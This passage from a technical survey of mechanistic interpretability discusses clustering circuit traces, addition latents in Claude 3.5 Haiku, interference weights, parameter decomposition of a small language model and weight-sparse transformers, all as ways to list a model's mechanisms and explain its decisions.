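When the program clustered prompts from several tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from just one task, even though the program wasn't given the task names. This is a fairly easy test, because a program that used only the text could probably separate sums from sentences about boxes too.

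Within tasks, the method worked best for the seven pairs with no transfer, where there was already good evidence of separate mechanisms. For these pairs, at least 87% of prompts landed in a cluster dominated by their own variant, compared with the 50% expected from random assignment. In four of the seven, the clusters' circuits clearly covered different variants. Random splits of the same prompts produced a visible boundary in two of the seven, so some apparent structure comes from splitting alone. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splits.

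The program also has to be told how many clusters to make. Rai and colleagues used a rule that compares how tight the clusters are with what random data would produce. Its answer varied with the clustering method, even on the same prompts:

| Model (prompts from all its tasks) | Number of clusters under four methods |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6, 7, 7, 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7, 8, 12, 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9, 11, 11, 11 |

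On smaller sets with two or three variants, the rule typically gave ten clusters, so the researchers set the number of clusters to the number of variants for their within-task tests. Those tests show how well the method can sort prompts when the number of kinds is already known, which it would not be for a new set of decisions.

### Decisions of several kinds at once

Clustering puts each decision in exactly one group, but one decision can draw on several mechanisms. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines three skills in GPT-2 Small. The simplest is passing information from one token to the next. The second, induction, completes a repeated pattern, so after "A B … A" the model predicts "B". The third continues a pattern set by worked examples in the prompt.

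When GPT-2 continues "Generate a question with a" with "question", induction is only part of the reason. Other skills also affect the output, and so does the model's habit of following certain words with certain others. To isolate one skill, the researchers made two altered versions of each text. One kept the background but removed the skill, and the other kept only the last token. They found circuits for all three versions and scored each path (a chain of components through the circuit) by

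$$\text{skill effect} = \frac{\text{samples where the path appears only in the original's circuit}}{\text{all samples}}$$

A path counted as part of the skill if its score was high enough. Without those paths, the circuit almost never produced the original token, while removing 500 random paths did much less damage. Part of that gap is to be expected, because the skill's paths were chosen for appearing in many samples and most random paths would appear in fewer.

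The paths for complex skills contained those for simpler ones. Induction included the paths for passing information between neighbouring tokens. In the indirect-object task, the mechanism that suppresses the repeated name included the paths for induction. The model's decision to output "Mary" in that task therefore belongs to several groups at once, some nested inside others.

A list of decision kinds could allow several kinds to apply to one decision, just as a dictionary allows many latents to fire on one token. Explaining a decision would then require identifying which kinds were involved and how they combined.

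### All 10,000 sums below 100

Addition shows what such a list might look like. There are $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, few enough to run every one. In their 2025 work on circuit tracing, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues ran them all on Claude 3.5 Haiku and plotted each latent's activity on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other.

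The plots are easy to read, and a few types of latent account for most of the pattern:

- A latent that responds to one of the two numbers appears as a stripe.
- A lookup latent responds to a combination, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. It appears as a regular lattice of $10 \times 10 = 100$ points.
- A latent that responds to the total appears as a diagonal line or band, because all pairs with the same total lie on a diagonal.

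For 36 + 59, one set of latents computes the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Another set estimates the total at around 92. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

In a tidy version of this scheme, 100 entries for pairs of last digits and 20 for ranges of ten numbers would specify the answers to all 10,000 sums. The real latents are messier, but a similarly short list covers the sums because each one combines at least two entries that also apply to many others. Within this small domain, the list comes close to meeting all four conditions of enumeration. Training fixes the latents in advance, the plot for each one suggests a label, researchers can check that label against every point on the grid, and the grid includes every sum.

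The grid covers only one way of phrasing the question, but there is some evidence that addition mechanisms carry over to other phrasings. In Llama, the circuit that Rai and colleagues found on sums written in digits scored 1.00 on questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", slightly higher than the 0.97 scored by the circuit found on those questions.

The number of kinds of addition depends on the level of detail at which we compare mechanisms. Edges in Rai and colleagues' circuits connect whole attention heads and MLPs, so 36 + 59 and 12 + 13 might have the same circuit even if they use different lookup latents. Addition could then count as one kind of decision at the level of heads and MLPs but more than a hundred at the level of latents.

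### Comparison with dictionaries

Many of these problems are familiar from dictionaries:

| | Dictionary of latents | Groups of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | Depends on the width researchers choose | Depends on the cut or the number of clusters |
| Overlap | Narrow latents can take over from general ones | Complex skills contain simpler ones |
| Gradual change | Several latents cover stretches of one curve | Neighbouring box positions share most of their circuit |
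| Effect of method | Different designs find different features | Different distances and clustering methods find different groups |
| Assigning a new case | One calculation per latent | Usually requires a trace |
| Material | Large amounts of general text | Usually prompts written for a few tasks |

The first four rows give no reason to accept lists of latents but reject lists of decision kinds. The two may also differ in how well they agree across models, since Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models, while GPT-2 and Pythia group the same 3,000 prompts differently. But three models and one task are limited evidence.

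The last two rows matter more. A dictionary's encoder handles new cases automatically, whereas Rai and colleagues say that how to assign new examples to clusters is an open question. One option is to trace each new prompt and pick the group with the most similar circuit. Franco and colleagues' method can produce the trace in a single run of the model, without a comparison prompt, though the trace doesn't explain why an MLP produced the signal it did. Researchers would still have to trace every new prompt, but the list of groups would save them the work of interpreting each trace.

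Anyone can tell which of GPT-2's two groups an indirect-object prompt belongs to by checking which name comes first. Researchers found this shortcut only after tracing thousands of prompts, and it works because the groups happen to match something visible in the text. No such shortcut is known for Gemma's groups.

The larger gap is the narrow range of decisions covered. The 3,000 indirect-object prompts come from 15 templates, and all the traces are of correct answers. Rai and colleagues likewise left out tasks that a model did too badly. Both choices make sense for studying how a model does something well, but we can learn little from the resulting groups about how it goes wrong, which is often what people want explained. Starting from ordinary text, as quanta discovery does, would cover a much wider range of decisions but require far more comparisons. Measuring the distance between every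 pair of traces takes about 4.5 million comparisons for 3,000 traces and 500 billion for a million. Clustering methods that compare each trace with a limited number of group centres avoid most of these comparisons, but someone must choose the number of groups first.

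## Listing mechanisms from the weights

Activations change with every prompt, but a model's weights stay the same once training ends, and every decision the model makes depends on them. If researchers could divide the weights into separate mechanisms, they could label each one before giving the model a prompt. They could then explain any decision as a combination of these mechanisms, without first tracing thousands of decisions and clustering the traces.

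The weights are in a sense a fixed and complete list, but nobody can label it entry by entry because a single weight in an ordinary model usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Researchers have tried to get more meaningful entries by reading the connections between a transcoder's latents, splitting the weights into components, and training models with far fewer weights.

### Connections between latents

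Part of the connection between two transcoder latents is the same for every prompt, because one latent writes to the residual stream in a direction that the other reads. Ameisen and colleagues measure this part with a simple kind of global weight:

$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} \mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot \mathbf{e}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the direction that latent $s$ writes into layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the direction that latent $t$ reads, and the sum covers the layers from $s$ up to $t$.

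The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million latents and nearly 50 trillion connections between them. Many of the strongest connections also seem meaningless. When the researchers took a latent that makes the model name a game and sorted its connections by strength, many of the top entries had no clear link to games.

The cause is superposition, which makes the directions of unrelated latents overlap, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a latent for chess openings happens to write in a direction that a latent for Danish tax law reads. The connection has a large weight but never affects an output on real text, because other inputs keep the tax latent below its threshold in texts about chess, and the chess latent is inactive in texts about Danish tax law. Researchers call such connections interference weights. Dropping the small weights doesn't remove interference weights, because useful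 and harmful connections occur at every size.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe interference as a central problem for moving from single examples to an account of the whole model. They studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid it. Only a small share of the latents is active on any one prompt, so a connection between unrelated latents, such as those for chess and Danish tax law, doesn't appear. Circuit tracing therefore works prompt by prompt partly because the weights are hard to read.

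Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by checking which latents fire together. They multiplied each weight by a statistic computed over a large sample of text:

$$V_{s \to t} \times \frac{\text{average of } a_s a_t}{\text{average of } a_t}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the latents' strengths. If two latents never fire together, the result is zero, even for a weight of 0.8. If $s$ fires at strength 10 whenever $t$ fires, a weight of only 0.02 gives 0.2. For the game latent, the filter kept a connection to "Ultimate frisbee" and removed many unrelated ones.

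But the filter also changes the ranking of connections that are not interference. Many tiny weights end up near the top because their latents often fire together. The filter also handles inhibition badly. For example, if a latent for familiar names always silenced one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" latents, the two would never be active together, so the product $a_s a_t$ would always be zero and the filter would delete the connection.

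The filter also makes the list depend on data again. A connection that matters only on unusual inputs gets a value near zero if the sample has no such inputs. Safety researchers wanted a list that covers inputs nobody has tried, and the filtered list is least reliable for those.

Restricting the latents to a small domain works better. For sums of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. That left 2,931 latents in the 18-layer model, and most of the connections between them made sense. Latents for the separate numbers feed the lookup latents, which feed the latents for totals.

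Reasoning about weights can also explain why the lookup step has to exist. Suppose a latent adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, with a total input of $h(a, b)$. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A latent for "the total is 5" would have to be above its threshold for both sums on the left and below it for both on the right, which is impossible. Computing a total therefore takes at least one intermediate step. This conclusion holds for every input, and no number of individual traces could establish it.

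Unfiltered global weights meet the first condition of enumeration because they exist before any new prompt arrives. Someone can label a connection by naming the latents at its ends, but labeling all 50 trillion would be impractical, and the interference weights have no meaning to label. People still judge whether a connection makes sense largely by inspecting it, so the scoring condition isn't met. Coverage is worse than the dictionary's because these weights leave out everything that passes through attention.

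### Splitting the weights into components

Global weights describe a transcoder, which may work differently from the model it approximates. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the model's own weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into components that must add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and processing each input should use as few components as possible.

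In the first version, every component was as large as the whole model, so a hundred components took up a hundred times the memory. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many components an input would use. Braun and colleagues had so far applied the method only to toy models.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the components much smaller. They split each weight matrix $W$ separately:

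$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

When the matrix acts on an activation $\mathbf{x}$, component $c$ contributes $(\mathbf{v}_c \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_c$. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which presents a later method of the same type, describes $\mathbf{v}_c$ as what the component reads and $\mathbf{u}_c$ as what it writes. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that are in superposition.

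A component's causal importance on an input is the extent to which the model needs it there. Measuring this directly would take far too many experiments, so the researchers train a predictor together with the components:

1. For each component, the predictor outputs an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1.
2. A program multiplies the component by a random number between $g_c$ and 1. A component with importance 1 stays intact, and one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between intact and absent.
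3. Training penalises any difference between this weakened model's output and the original output. It also penalises high importances, since the predictor could otherwise call everything important.

The random weakening matters because components can cancel each other out. If one adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged. A test that removed all supposedly unimportant components together would not show that either one matters. Weakening them by different random amounts changes the score, so training has to give both a high importance.

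The method did well on toy models. With 20 components available for the pentagon network of Elhage and colleagues, the method used five, one per feature, and training shrank the rest to almost nothing.

A harder case was a network with 50 neurons that had learned to compute 100 simple functions. The method found 100 components in the matrix leading into the neurons, one for each function. In the matrix leading out, it found a single block of 50 components that act together, whereas the earlier method had split that matrix into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the single block more accurate and attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen setting. But they were originally unsure which answer to expect, even though the network was small and trained on a known task.

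### A decomposed language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The main change was to add an adversary. The method still weakens the unimportant components at random, but a program also searches for the pattern of weakening that damages the output most.

This requirement is meant to exclude decompositions that act as lookup tables. Such a decomposition could have one component for each training text, marked as important only for that text, that reproduces the right output. It would be much like a dictionary with one latent per data point. But the adversary could ruin the output by partly switching on thousands of the other components.

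The researchers allowed 38,912 components across the model's 24 weight matrices, excluding the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back. Just under 10,000 were in use after training, with an average of 205 important at each token position. When further runs varied the number allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, however, used more latents whenever they were allowed more. The length of this list therefore seems to depend on the model, whereas researchers largely choose the length of a dictionary. This is some of the best evidence so far that a model has its own mechanisms to list, though the detailed test covers only one small language model.

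Researchers can label and score these components much as they do latents. Here, they showed a language model several passages in which a component is important and one in which it isn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, the components scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents. Some components still have mixed meanings. One is important for female names and words about women, but also in a range of other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

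The list includes attention, which attribution graphs usually take as given. One component responds to words like "is" at the position doing the attending, and another responds to "it" at the position being attended to. Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Most attention components are spread over several heads, so a list of heads would not separate them.

The components jointly cover nearly all of the decomposed weights, but the ones marked as important don't account for all of the model's behaviour. With every component intact, the model's loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. When only the important components are kept, the loss rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model reached losses in that range after about 8% to 12% of its training.

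The supposedly unimportant components are not always safe to ignore. An adversarial search changed the output moderately after 20 steps (a divergence of 0.83). After 320 steps, the divergence was 40, and the output had little to do with the original. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should survive every attack, because an adversary can also exploit faint interference in circuits that otherwise do almost nothing. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

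### Models with few weights

Another option is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They keep fewer weights as training goes on, until only about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

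The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it while they held everything else at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals, one that marks any opening quote and one that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the output.

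Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside a list, which needs two. The average should fall as the text gets longer. If two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, then two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short simple one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. It also closed too many brackets when a comment before a simple list contained extra open ones. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

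Here the researchers understood a mechanism once and used it to predict decisions they had never traced. But they found the mechanism by starting from a chosen task, not by reading the weights alone, and they spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted. The four main parts of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9, so the researchers think someone could find it without examples of the task. They are much less hopeful about the bracket circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

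*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Weight-sparse models therefore come closest so far to having mechanisms that can be listed from the weights. The nonzero weights form a fixed and complete list, and people can label many of them separately.

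These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models.

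Researchers have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect. If this works more widely, a readable list of the sparse model's mechanisms could describe a model that people actually use, though only indirectly, because the mechanisms listed would still be the sparse model's.

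### From the list to one decision

Even with a perfect list of mechanisms, explaining a decision would require finding out which of them acted and how they combined. In Bushnaq and colleagues' example, their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". On average, 205 components are important at each position, so the three words involve around 600 uses of a component. Many of these have nothing to do with "her", so the researchers ran a new search for the ones that did.

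Six components were enough when the only requirement was that they produce "her". Four carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb and promote pronouns such as "her". On their own, the six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. But when an adversary partly switched on the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six components promote "her" but do not suppress its competitors, and Lipton's account of contrastive explanation would require both.

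When the researchers required the selection to withstand the adversary, it grew to 150 components, and the adversary still lowered the probability to 0.443. They did not try to understand all 150. Their diagram of how these components influenced each other also can't be run as a program, because it gives the strength of each influence on this prompt but not the rule behind it.

Similarly, a dictionary's list of latents doesn't show which ones are active in a given activation, but this is easy to find by running the encoder.

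The trained predictor estimates the importance of every component in one pass, but its answers, unlike the encoder's, are not correct by definition. An importance of zero is a prediction about what would happen if someone weakened that component together with any of the others. With about 9,800 unimportant components at a position, there are around $10^{2940}$ ways to choose which to remove, and the adversary's success shows that some of the predictions are wrong. The predictor also estimates importance for the model's whole output, so finding the components that matter for a single word such as "her" took a separate search of 2,000 steps.

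Combining the components is harder still, because contributions within one matrix add up, but the next layer may respond to their total in a way that no single contribution explains. Suppose a neuron fires only when its input exceeds 1, and two components contribute 0.8 each. Removing either one stops it from firing. If each contributed 1.2, the neuron would still fire with either one removed. The same list of components can therefore require different explanations of why the neuron fires.

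But the encoder only has to describe an activation. Describing a decision at that level, for example by listing the 205 components marked as important at the last position, would take nearly as little work. Explaining why the model made a decision takes more work than describing it, and the same is true of explaining why a latent fired.

The size of the gap depends on how much the mechanisms interact. It nearly disappears for the quotation circuit, because anyone who knows the mechanism can look at a new string and explain which quotation mark will close it. The gap is largest in systems where most decisions involve hundreds of components with no recurring pattern. Ordinary software varies in the same way. A programmer can sometimes explain a wrong result from the source code alone, but may also have to step through the run that produced it.

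A shared list at least makes later explanations quicker. When the researchers replaced the princess with a prince, the graph for "his" had 160 components, and 95 of them had appeared at the same positions in the princess graph. Someone who had already labelled the first graph would have only 65 new entries to look up. Some of this overlap has little to do with pronouns, because some components are important on almost every token.

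Bushnaq and colleagues hope to merge such explanations. If components $S_1$ explain the output on prompt $x_1$ and $S_2$ the output on another prompt, adding the second set should leave the first explanation intact:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

The researchers are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough to merge the two pronoun graphs. If it is, the merged graph would have 215 entries, and researchers could add more prompts until they had an account of pronouns in general. The model uses only about 10,000 components, so labelling them would eventually end, but working out how they combine would end only if the same combinations kept recurring.
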